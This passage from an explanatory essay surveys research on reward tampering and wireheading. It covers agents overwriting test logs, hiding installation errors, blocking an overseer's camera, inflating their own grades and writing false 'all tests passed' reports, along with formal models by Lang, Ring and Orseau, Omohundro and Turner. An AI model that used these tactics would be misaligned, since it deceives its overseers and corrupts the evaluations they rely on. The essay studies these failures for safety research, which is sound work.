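Advani then used five language models to judge whether the agents had completed their tasks, with several kinds of prompt. The best result was 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 perfectly separates false successes from real ones. Even giving the judges a full specification of the task didn't raise the result above 0.65. The judges gave runs with confident words such as "successfully" completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, regardless of the outcome. In most conditions they also had the results of the agent's commands, so the problem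 was partly that they gave the agent's claims too much weight.

The study shows what training against judges like these would reward. Because the judges monitored the agents and did not set their rewards, it is not evidence that training made the agents claim success falsely. Human judges who see only part of a result can make similar mistakes.

In the benchmark's telecom tasks, a simulated user could check the outcome independently, and only 3 percent of failures were false successes. Advani suggests that this check may help, but notes that testing the explanation would require more such environments.

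### When the grader reads files that the agent can change

Suppose that a test program writes its results to a log, the grader reads the log, and the agent has permission to edit it. This setup has all the parts of the delusion box. The pump program's behavior is part of the inner environment, and the log carries information about it to the grader. A command that replaces every failure in the log with a pass serves as d.

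Kumar and colleagues' REALab platform makes this kind of channel physical by storing rewards in registers made of objects that the agent can move in a simulated world. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes one register made of two blocks. Disturbing the offset block corrupts the reward for the next step, while disturbing the base block corrupts the reward at every later step. Similarly, a coding agent that edits a log changes one result, but one that edits the script that writes the logs can change all later results.

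A coding agent may also find the channel easily, because one command can list the files it has permission to edit. This could bring p close to 1 without much exploration. We would need to measure how often agents then use this access.

The channel depends on the setup. If the grader copies the final program to a protected machine and runs its own tests there, editing the old log doesn't affect the score. Everitt and colleagues state more generally that reward tampering can occur when the agent acts in the environment where its rewards are computed. A coding agent may meet this condition for one file but not for another.

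The survival result is harder to apply here because a typical coding run ends with one score, so the agent has no later rewards to protect by keeping its program intact. An agent would be closer to Ring and Orseau's model if it received rewards over a long period and its actions could affect changes to its own program.

### Shared and separate observations

An agent that falsifies its own observations may lose information it needs. Everitt and colleagues note that this loss reduces the incentive to tamper when the agent and its reward function share an observation. If they have separate observations, the agent can give the reward function false input and still observe the world accurately.

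Both cases appear in Ring and Orseau's paper. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker replace the observations they would need for other purposes, while the reward-seeker changes only the reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also separates the reward from other observations, by defining self-delusion as a function from the true reward to the observed reward.

Suppose a coding agent has two jobs on the same pump program. A grader scores the first from a log that the agent can overwrite, and scores the second on a protected machine. On the first job, the agent averages 0.7 if it works honestly and gets 1 if it overwrites the log. Seeing the test results from the first job raises its average on the second from 0.5 to 0.9.

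| What the agent does | First job | Second job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the log alone | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Overwrites the log before anyone has read it | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Overwrites the log but sees the results elsewhere | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

If the log is the agent's only source of test results, overwriting it gains 0.3 on the first job but loses 0.4 on the second, so honest work scores higher. If the agent can see the results elsewhere, overwriting the log gains 0.3 and loses nothing. Even when the log is the only source, honest work scores higher only if there is a second job whose log the agent can't overwrite. If it could overwrite both logs, it would get full marks without needing the test results.

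Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a small grid world in which the agent can block a camera without losing any of its own view. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each block it pushes into a hole, minus 0.01 for each step. The camera is supposed to end the episode after the first block goes in. If the agent puts a block in front of the camera, the episode continues and it can push both blocks into the hole. This increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

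Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but an agent trained only on the immediate reward and an overseer's approval of each step did not, because later rewards did not affect its choices.

The separation can also be built into the evaluation. In the model from *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), the agent sees the full state at every step, while the evaluator sees only a partial observation of the run. The agent can exploit the evaluator's view without altering it, by choosing a run that looks good in that view even if the unobserved parts go badly.

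A coding agent often has observations separate from its grader's, even if no one planned it that way. The agent sees the test results in its transcript when it runs the tests, and it can then edit the log that the grader reads. Making both use the same log wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could read the log before changing it. If the grader also read the full transcript, it would see the original results and the command that replaced them, so editing the log alone would no longer hide a failed test.

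## Graders that see only part of what happened

A grader can work as its developers built it and still give bad work a high score, because it sees too little of what the model did. Suppose a coding agent runs hundreds of commands to repair the pump program, and a person compares two such runs by reading their logs, which nobody has tampered with. If a good run and a bad run can leave the same log, the person has to guess which kind of run produced it, and training rewards whatever leads them to guess that the run was good.

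*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of RLHF in which the human evaluator has to guess in this way.

### How the evaluator guesses

In the model, a run is a sequence of states s with a true return G(s), the sum of the rewards for its states. The agent sees the states. The human sees only an observation o, such as a log, and has a belief B(s | o), which is the probability they give to each sequence after seeing o. The human's estimate of the return is the average over that belief:

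$$\hat{G}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

The human then chooses between two runs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using these estimates as the scores. This is an optimistic model of a human evaluator, since it assumes that they know what they want and that their only weakness is missing information.

Ordinary RLHF ignores the human's belief and treats each choice as if the human had compared the runs themselves. If each state always produces the same observation, with unlimited data the reward model learns the human's estimate Ĝ instead of G. Training therefore favours the policy whose runs look best to the human on average.

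A run can look better or worse than it is. Lang and colleagues call the first gap the overestimation error and the second the underestimation error, and they define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one with the highest true return:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and looks better to the human.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and a lower true return. It sacrifices real value to make its work look as good as it is.

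Neither definition requires the model to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best, then at least one of the two failures has occurred. This is because a policy's apparent return equals its true return plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. If the learned policy looks better than the optimal one but is actually worse, it must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both.

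### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1, and a working CUDA installation is worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. A failure hidden this way subtracts 6, because the human dislikes it slightly more. The attempt succeeds half the time.

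A successful installation always appears in the log, so if the log mentions only the drivers, the agent either stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of 1 − 6 = −5. A human who thinks these equally likely values such a log at −2, and a log with a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4.

| After installing the drivers | True return | Return as it looks to the human |
|---|---|---|
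| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, although the policy that logs them is better. The policy that hides errors has an overestimation error of 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, compared with zero for the one that logs them, so this is deceptive inflation.

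The result depends on how suspicious the human is. If they believe with probability q that a log without CUDA conceals a failure, they value that log at 1 − 6q. Hiding is advantageous when this value exceeds −4, which happens when q is below 5/6. In simulations, the learned behavior switched at the predicted point.

Once the agent always hides its errors, a log without CUDA always means a failure was hidden, so the correct value of q is 1 and hiding errors should no longer increase the agent's reward. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the agent's policy would make no error on average. But a frozen reward model still reflects the beliefs people held when they made the comparisons, even after training has changed the policy.

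### Paying to look good

In the paper's other example, an agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The chance of success is again one half. Success adds 5 to the payoff and failure subtracts 1. By default the log records only failures, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The agent can turn on detailed logging, which shows when an installation succeeded but subtracts 1 because the human doesn't want to read it.

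The default setting is best, with an expected gain of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, compared with 1.5 for detailed logging. But suppose the human believes that a silent log means success only 10 percent of the time. They value a silent log at 0.5, so the default appears to be worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25. Detailed logging still appears to be worth 1.5, so RLHF chooses it. This choice is an example of overjustification, and it lowers the true expected gain by 0.5.

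A more trusting human does no better. If they believe silence means success 90 percent of the time, skipping NumPy altogether appears to be worth 4.5, so RLHF selects a policy that skips it.

### When feedback still determines the true return

In both examples, the developers ignore the human's limited view. If they instead knew the human's beliefs exactly and built them into the reward model's training, they could determine Ĝ(o) for every observation, up to a constant, from unlimited comparisons. They could recover G from these averages only if no other return function would give the same ones.

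Lang and colleagues call the set of changes to G that would leave the comparisons as they are the ambiguity, and write it as

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The first part, ker B, contains every change that averages to zero under the human's belief, whatever they observe. The second, im Γ, contains every change that altering the rewards of individual states could produce. If the zero change is the only one in both, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy.

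The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. Suppose the human thinks the two cases are equally likely and values each at 11. A return function that gives −9 to success with logging on and 31 to success with errors discarded also averages 11. It fits every comparison the human could make, and an agent trained on it would discard errors.

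The ambiguity disappears in the NumPy example. Only two runs share a log, the one that stops after Python and the one that installs NumPy silently. Because a return is a sum of rewards for states, the value of stopping can be worked out from other runs whose logs each fit only one run. The average over the two runs that share a log then gives the value of installing NumPy silently.

Lang and colleagues tested both approaches on four versions of these examples with a simulated human. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four. Training that accounted for the human's beliefs found the best policy in three and failed in the version with hidden errors worked through above. The researchers attributed one of the three successes, where some ambiguity also remained, to luck.

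If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the human's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about the return. But even approximate beliefs are hard to get, since nobody has a complete picture of a computer's state in mind. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a belief as a list of how strongly certain features are present. The ambiguity then disappears if the beliefs for all possible observations linearly span every combination of features that can occur. The paper concedes, however, that precise modelling is unrealistic, because developers don't even have a list of the features that people use.

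### An experiment with human evaluators

The best-known experimental evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, whose models learned to win approval for wrong answers. They hired 35 evaluators for the reading task and 10 computing students for the programming task, and drew 250 questions from each dataset. Evaluators had ten minutes for each program. A second version of the reading task used a reward model trained on judgments of that kind of task.

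| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazier.

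These results are now mainly of historical interest, partly because the models were small and partly because the code did not match the described setup. The training reward and the intended reward were supposed to take the same inputs, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the reward model for the reading task never received the passage. It could therefore judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy received passages cut from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, which, by GPT-4o's assessment, left 86 to 88 percent of the questions unanswerable.

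Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model and prompts that asked for reasoning, and they showed the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they again left out part of the passage but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but the reward hacking didn't return, so the missing text can't fully explain it. They reran only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the human study.

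Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a reasonable defence of restricting the reward model, but it doesn't justify withholding the passage from the policy. In Lang and colleagues' model, the agent sees everything and has an honest option that the human undervalues. A policy that hasn't seen the passage can rarely do better than guess, so it has little to improve except its persuasiveness. The experiment is therefore good evidence about policies that lack the information they need to answer, but weak evidence about RLHF in general. Even so, Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

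*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives the general claim some support. It found that RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent. In its benchmark of marketplace conversations, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### What coding agents report

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that coding agents wrote about their own work in real conversations with developers. In 162 of them (37 percent), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. Of a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69 percent overstated success.

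*AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the record of their actions. Nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. Deceptive inflation would produce errors in this direction, but a report that admits failure also makes fewer claims that could be false.

An agent can overstate its results without contradicting anything it has seen. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 cases in which a grader failed an agent's work. In 61 percent of them, the agent's last test run had passed and it claimed success. In at least 14 percent, the agent's test output had named a test that the grader later marked as failed, and the test was still failing the last time the output mentioned it.

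Deliberate shortcuts seem to be less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small programming jobs, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished solution. In 12 runs, most configurations never once took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. This behavior is much narrower than making any unsupported claim, so its low rate is compatible with the 37 percent.

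All these studies observed agents after training. They show that a grader who trusted the agents' reports would often reward work that wasn't done, but they don't show that such a grader had taught the agents to overstate what they did.

### Is a false report tampering?

Suppose the tests on the pump program fail, but the agent writes "all tests passed" and the grader reads only that report. Is this reward tampering or reward gaming?

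Misleading the grader is arguably gaming rather than tampering, because the grading process hasn't changed. The grader receives the text as the agent wrote it and applies the same rule as before. In Lang and colleagues' model, the function from states to observations is also fixed, and the agent only chooses states that produce good-looking observations. If misleading the grader were enough for tampering, a padded answer or a persuasive bad argument would count too, and hardly any reward gaming would be left. The distinction is also useful in practice, because locking the log and the test files prevents an agent from editing them but doesn't affect what it writes in a report.

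A false report is arguably a form of tampering. A designer who scores the report presumably wants "all tests passed" to appear only when the tests have passed, and a false report breaks that relation as much as an edited log does. Both give the grader the same wrong belief about the tests and earn the same score. Lang and colleagues did not analyze such cases. They assumed that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and they excluded systems that tell people the results of their own actions.

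One criterion is whether the grader would have received accurate input if the agent had not interfered. A failed test appears in the log unless someone removes it, but there is no accurate report until the agent writes one. By this criterion, the false report is better classed as reward gaming, unless the designer has explicitly made the agent part of the measuring instrument.

In an example from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, an agent identified a defect and left it in place. It reported that all tests were passing and did not mention the defect. The claim was true of the tests the agent could see, so the agent exploited only what the tests don't cover, which is gaming on either view.

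The agent that discards CUDA's error messages is harder to classify. Lang and colleagues treat "failed with errors hidden" as another state of the environment, one that produces an empty log, so formally the channel never changes. An engineer would more likely say that errors normally reach the log and that the agent stopped them. By the test above, this is input tampering, because the installer would have reported the failure on its own. Whether the command counts as input tampering therefore depends on whether the modeller treats the logging setup as part of the world or part of the grader.

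The answer also depends on the grader staying fixed. If developers later train a new reward model on people's reactions to false reports, those reports do change how it scores future work.

### Showing the grader more

One remedy for a misleading report is to let the grader also read the record of the run. Yang and colleagues built a detector that breaks a report into separate claims and compares each with the agent's earlier actions. On 419 reports it scored 93 percent on macro-F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The same model (GPT-6 Astra) scored about 13 points lower when simply asked whether it could find unfaithful claims. But the human labels used to score the detector were also based on the records, so neither can reflect anything the records leave out. In Yang and colleagues' study of challenged claims, the records were insufficient to settle 56 of 395.

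A longer record also takes longer to check. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* therefore trains a monitor to search the full run for deception while the agent trains against it. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's accusations and penalizes the agent for those it confirms. With a perfect verifier and large enough penalties, neither the agent nor the monitor gains by being unfaithful.

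An imperfect verifier is good enough if its errors are small. Suppose it should give the monitor 1 for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly finding none, and −1 for a false accusation or a missed case. If its scores are off by at most 0.4, a correct "nothing found" gets at least −0.4 and a false accusation at most −0.6, so honest reporting still scores higher. If they can be off by 0.6, a false accusation can score higher. The penalties must also exceed what the agent gains by deceiving. The method reduced deception in experiments with models of four to eight billion parameters, but it can only penalize deception that appears in the run's record.

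A grader that reruns the tests on a protected machine doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of them, but it still can't see anything the tests don't check.

Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgments from partial views with a few from full views, which take more work to collect. Runs that nobody inspects fully would still be graded from the partial view. They also suggest letting the human question the model about what it did. The answers could in principle reveal any fact the model knows, but they are more text from the same model, and checking whether they match what the model has learned is an unsolved problem. Giving the grader the model's chain of thought would also let it see more of what happened, but could make that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

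Closing one gap in a grader can also push the model towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized long answers during training because reward models tend to overrate them. The answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test outputs can't show whether a correction worked or moved the problem elsewhere. They recommend checking the outputs of a model optimized against the corrected reward and measuring features that the correction did not target.

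## The wireheading argument and its premises

An agent that works for a reward signal might get more reward by seizing control of the signal than by doing its job. This is what wireheading means here, though writers have also used the word for other things. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains kept pressing a lever for stimulation and ignored food.

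The argument that an advanced agent would wirehead has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.
2. Some available action gives the agent control of its reward signal.
3. Controlling the signal yields more reward than doing the task.
4. The agent therefore takes control of the signal.

The conclusion follows if the agent knows about the action and what it yields. For example, Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker programs a delusion box to show the maximum reward. It is harder to determine whether real systems satisfy the premises.

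### The reply from present utility

The classical reply is about agents that can edit their own code, and so could replace their utility functions with ones that are trivially easy to satisfy. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification, because an agent compares possible futures using the function it has now. If an agent that loves books considers a change that would make it love burning them, it predicts a future of burned books, gives that future a low value and rejects the change. Hibbard's proof about self-rewriting agents later relied on the same reasoning.

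The same idea appears in the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. According to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), the machine can even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of a conference talk, gives three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to its own stored value, so that the agent can satisfy the function by changing that value. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, and show this desire to its opponent as a deterrent. All three arise because the function is physically stored, and the storage can affect what happens.

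Omohundro illustrates wireheading with a chess robot that stores its number of wins in an internal register. If its utility is the number in the register, the robot can increase the number without playing. He says the problem goes away if designers state the utility in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

The cellar controller shows why the reply covers changes to the function but not changes to its inputs. One controller has the utility function U, which is 1 for a dry cellar, and another has u, which is 1 for a "dry" reading. Each can run the pump, lift the sensor, or replace its function with one that always returns 1 and then leave the pump off. The probabilities are the same as before, and each controller judges the plans by its current function.

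| Plan | Value under U | Value under u |
|---|---|---|
| Run the pump | 0.95 | 0.955 |
| Replace the function, leave the pump off | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lift the sensor, leave the pump off | 0.70 | 1 |

Neither controller replaces its function, because a future without the pump scores worse under the one it has now. But the controller with u lifts the sensor, which leaves u unchanged and gives it an input that scores higher.

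The Gödel machine has the same gap. Schmidhuber gives its typical utility as the expected sum of future reward inputs. In one of his example axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The axiom doesn't specify what must happen in the world for the bits to be 1, so a machine that could set them itself could prove that it should. He also describes an environment, which he calls uninteresting, where the best policy is to repeat one action that stimulates a pleasure centre. The machine might then delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, to repeat the action faster.

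Omohundro also claimed that almost all systems would protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption". This is plausible for a robot that wants to win chess games, because it needs an accurate count of its wins to plan. But a robot that wants a large number in the register that holds the count has no reason to regard increasing that number as corruption.

The reply therefore works against wireheading only for an agent whose utility is about the world, and such an agent doesn't satisfy the premise about expected reward. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, develops the idea into a design principle for reinforcement-learning agents, but that principle too addresses changes to the reward function.

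### When the agent learns its goal from rewards

Designers can't simply choose a utility function about the world if the agent has to learn its goal from the rewards they send. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the rewards are ambiguous. An agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied the designers, and no observation can refute this.

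Suppose a householder sends the controller a 1 after every dry night and a 0 after every flood. The data fit both the hypothesis that the goal is a dry cellar and the hypothesis that the goal is for a 1 to arrive. The controller could test these by arranging for a 1 to arrive after a flood. That reward would fit the second hypothesis and count against the first. The data could never count against the second hypothesis in this way, because the evidence consists of arriving rewards.

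This argument strongly supports the premise about expected reward, but only for a particular kind of agent. Cohen and colleagues analyze an advanced agent in an unknown environment that treats rewards as evidence about its goal and then plans to achieve that goal. Their conclusion depends on several assumptions. A language model in training usually does neither of these things, at least not by design, because the score goes to the training algorithm rather than to the model.

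That also limits the present-utility reply, which is about changes that an agent chooses. A model in training doesn't choose its updates. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters after each batch of outputs, even if the new version would be worse by the old version's standards. The model could resist only indirectly, by producing outputs that it expected to lead to the updates it preferred.

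Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether training a model to follow a set of principles would protect it from later rewards for breaking them. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a short constitution with rules such as "Never Game an Evaluation", then trained it in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They measured cheating with programming problems whose tests contradicted the task, so only a cheating solution could pass.

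Without the constitution, training raised the model's cheating rate from 3 to 38 percent on one set of problems. Models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it did not reduce the cheating. Some effect of the earlier training remained, since these models still cheated less than the original model on simple written tasks unlike the coding environments.

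A second experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. Models with the constitution had reached only 60 percent by then, but after 120 steps they had roughly caught up. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model.

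These models may never have had stable goals of the kind Omohundro and Schmidhuber described. The experiment still shows that training can make a model act against principles it has learned to state and mostly follow, though it doesn't show that the models came to want reward.

### Whether a trained model aims at reward

Alexander Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued since 2022 that reward shapes a policy without becoming its aim. His argument is mainly about policy-gradient algorithms, which include those that developers commonly use on language models. The simplest is REINFORCE. After the model writes a reply y to a prompt x and gets reward r, the algorithm changes the model's parameters θ as follows:

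$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes the same reply more likely, η is a step size, and b is a baseline, such as a running average of recent rewards. If the baseline is 0.6, a reply with a reward of 0.9 becomes more likely, with a weight of 0.3, and a reply with a reward of 0.4 becomes less likely, with a weight of 0.2. Reward determines the size and direction of the change, but the formula doesn't require the model to represent, predict or want reward.

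Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when it puts trash in a can. The button strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to the result, such as recognizing trash and moving towards it. The robot may later learn how the button works. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, but the robot's existing habits are about trash and give it no reason to start. If the robot is intelligent and cares about clearing trash, it can also predict that becoming a button-presser would leave the trash where it is. This last step applies the present-utility reply to a goal that came from training.

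One objection is that training selects policies with high reward, so it should produce policies that seek reward. Turner answers that the same argument would wrongly predict that people mostly care about spreading their genes, since evolution selected for that. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies reward during training. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a target, and the target is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly.

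Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement-learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these theorems require the agent to try every action often enough, including seizing the reward signal, and that no agent explores the real world so thoroughly. He accepts that AIXI would maximize its reward signal, because Hutter defined it to do so, but doubts that AIXI shows how trained systems will behave.

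Many people took the spread of reward hacking in language models as evidence against this view. In a December 2025 post, Turner answered that "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. A model might try to increase the reward number for its own sake, or it might find an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. He says almost all observed cases are the second kind. Turner also points to an Anthropic experiment where, in about 33,000 trials, a model trained on gameable tasks very rarely rewrote its reward function when it had the chance. That is evidence that gaming doesn't readily spread to tampering, although the training had not yet rewarded tampering.

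He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. A pump agent that passed the tests by cheating would not meet this definition unless it would also give up a working pump for a higher score. Few experiments make models choose between reward and the completed task.

### How far the objection reaches

Critics reply that a training algorithm that doesn't plan can still produce a model that does. They are correct that the formula above doesn't specify what the resulting network computes, so it can't rule out a network that predicts reward and searches for ways to get it. But this only shows that reward-seeking is possible. Whether training produces it depends on which kinds of reasoning the model already has and which of them the reward strengthens.

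On that point, the critics have a stronger case for language models than they did in 2022. Turner had argued that a system wouldn't know about reward early in training, so thoughts about reward could not become established then. He has withdrawn this argument because a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons "a high score requires X" and doing X succeeds, training can strengthen the reasoning along with the action. It may also have learned from its training text that advanced AIs seek reward, and act accordingly. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it without explicit instructions or demonstrations.

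Evidence about motives is hard to interpret. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might want reward. It might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from text about AI, or pursuing reward as a means to another goal.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking, but warns against focusing only on reward. A model could instead have the goal of getting each of its actions reinforced, or of being deployed by developers. These goals could produce the same high scores in training but different behavior afterwards. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes misalignment in current systems as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to this broader family of motivations.

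The goal of getting a high score may not be simpler to learn than a collection of habits. A model with this goal still has to know how to repair a pump program, and the goal provides very little of that knowledge. On the other hand, when a model is trained on thousands of different tasks, one thing the tasks have in common is that a grader scores the result.

The premise about expected reward is therefore true of AIXI by definition, and may be true of some trained models. The fact that developers train language models with reward is not enough to establish the premise for them. But the argument's conclusion can sometimes hold without this premise, as an experiment with self-grading shows.

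### The self-grading experiment

Africa and Ting ran the most direct language-model test of the other two premises. Their models wrote an answer and then a grade for it.

Their theory distinguishes the reward that the designer intends, which depends on the true state, from the reward that the system pays, which depends only on an observation. A task-focused action can change the observation only by changing the state. A wireheading action can change the observation directly. With rewards between 0 and 1, they assume three conditions:

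- **Manipulation:** in every state, the wireheading action has an expected reward of 1.
- **Task limit:** every task-focused action has an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1.
- **Availability:** the agent can take the wireheading action in every state.

As with the delusion box, wireheading at every step is then the best policy. With a discount factor γ below 1, it is worth 1/(1 − γ), while one honest step followed by the best possible actions is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

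$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r > 0.$$

With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.2, wireheading at every step is worth 10, and one honest step followed by wireheading is worth at most 9.2. The difference of 0.8 would be the same if γ were 0, so the result holds even for an agent that doesn't care about future rewards.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its conditions. If an action always earns the maximum reward and honest work always earns less, that action must be the best one. Developers can use the lemma to decide what to look for in a training setup, but not to estimate how often such an action exists.

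Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples of a task. In each round the model produced one response, received one reward and was updated once. The tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. The experiment's design guaranteed an opportunity to wirehead, because the model could always write a grade of 1.

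The prompts were the same whether or not the grade set the reward, so the link to reward explains why inflation on summaries was about 0.92 with the link and 0.55 without it. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when grades set the reward. When they didn't, inflation was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic, so the models sometimes graded themselves slightly lower than they deserved.

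The researchers suggest that manipulation is more attractive on ambiguous tasks because honest work has a lower expected reward. Another, simpler factor is that lower accuracy leaves more room for inflation, which is the average grade minus the average accuracy, because grades can't exceed 1. Mistral-7B was right on about 75 percent of the arithmetic questions, so it could inflate its grades by at most about 0.25. A model whose summaries score 0.05 can inflate its grades by up to 0.95.

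ROUGE, the quality measure for summaries, compares the words in a summary with those in a reference summary. A good summary in different words can get a low score, so some of the 0.55 may come from ROUGE scoring good summaries too low instead of from overconfidence. This doesn't explain why inflation was greater when the model's grades set the reward. Part of that increase came from worse summaries, as quality fell to about 0.05, compared with 0.20 when ROUGE set the reward. If quality was also about 0.20 when the model's grades had no effect, then about 0.22 of the extra 0.37 came from higher grades and about 0.15 from worse summaries.

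The training method can produce both changes even if the model has no plan to gain reward. If the baseline is 0.75, a grade of 1 gives the whole response a weight of 0.25, and a grade of 0.6 gives it a weight of −0.15, so high grades become more likely. The update applies to the summary as well as the grade, so a poor summary followed by a 1 also becomes more likely. Once the model nearly always writes 1, the baseline approaches 1 and the updates become very small.

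One-step training is therefore enough to produce the effect. The model doesn't have to know that its grades set its reward, so the experiment doesn't refute Turner. It shows that training rewarded grade inflation and produced more of it. To find out whether the models had come to value reward, someone would have to move the reward to a different channel and see whether they pursued it there.

### Control and payoff with other graders

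A frozen grader that reads single replies has no reward channel for the model to seize, but the lemma's conditions could still hold. Suppose a judge gives full marks to any reply that contains the phrase "verified by an expert". The model can always write the phrase, which always earns 1 and so beats any honest reply that earns less. The mathematics is the same as with self-grades, but the model has only exploited a bad scoring rule, which is reward gaming by the definitions used here.

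The self-grade is harder to classify because it is part of the output. Like the false report about the pump program, an inflated grade leaves the scoring rule unchanged. But here the designer has explicitly made the model part of the measuring instrument, so inflating the grade counts as input tampering. Africa and Ting call this wireheading and distinguish it from an ordinary flaw in a score because the two need different fixes. Developers can address an ordinary flaw by specifying the reward better, but preventing wireheading requires a setup in which the model doesn't control the measurement. A better rubric for self-grades wouldn't help if the model could still write any number it liked.

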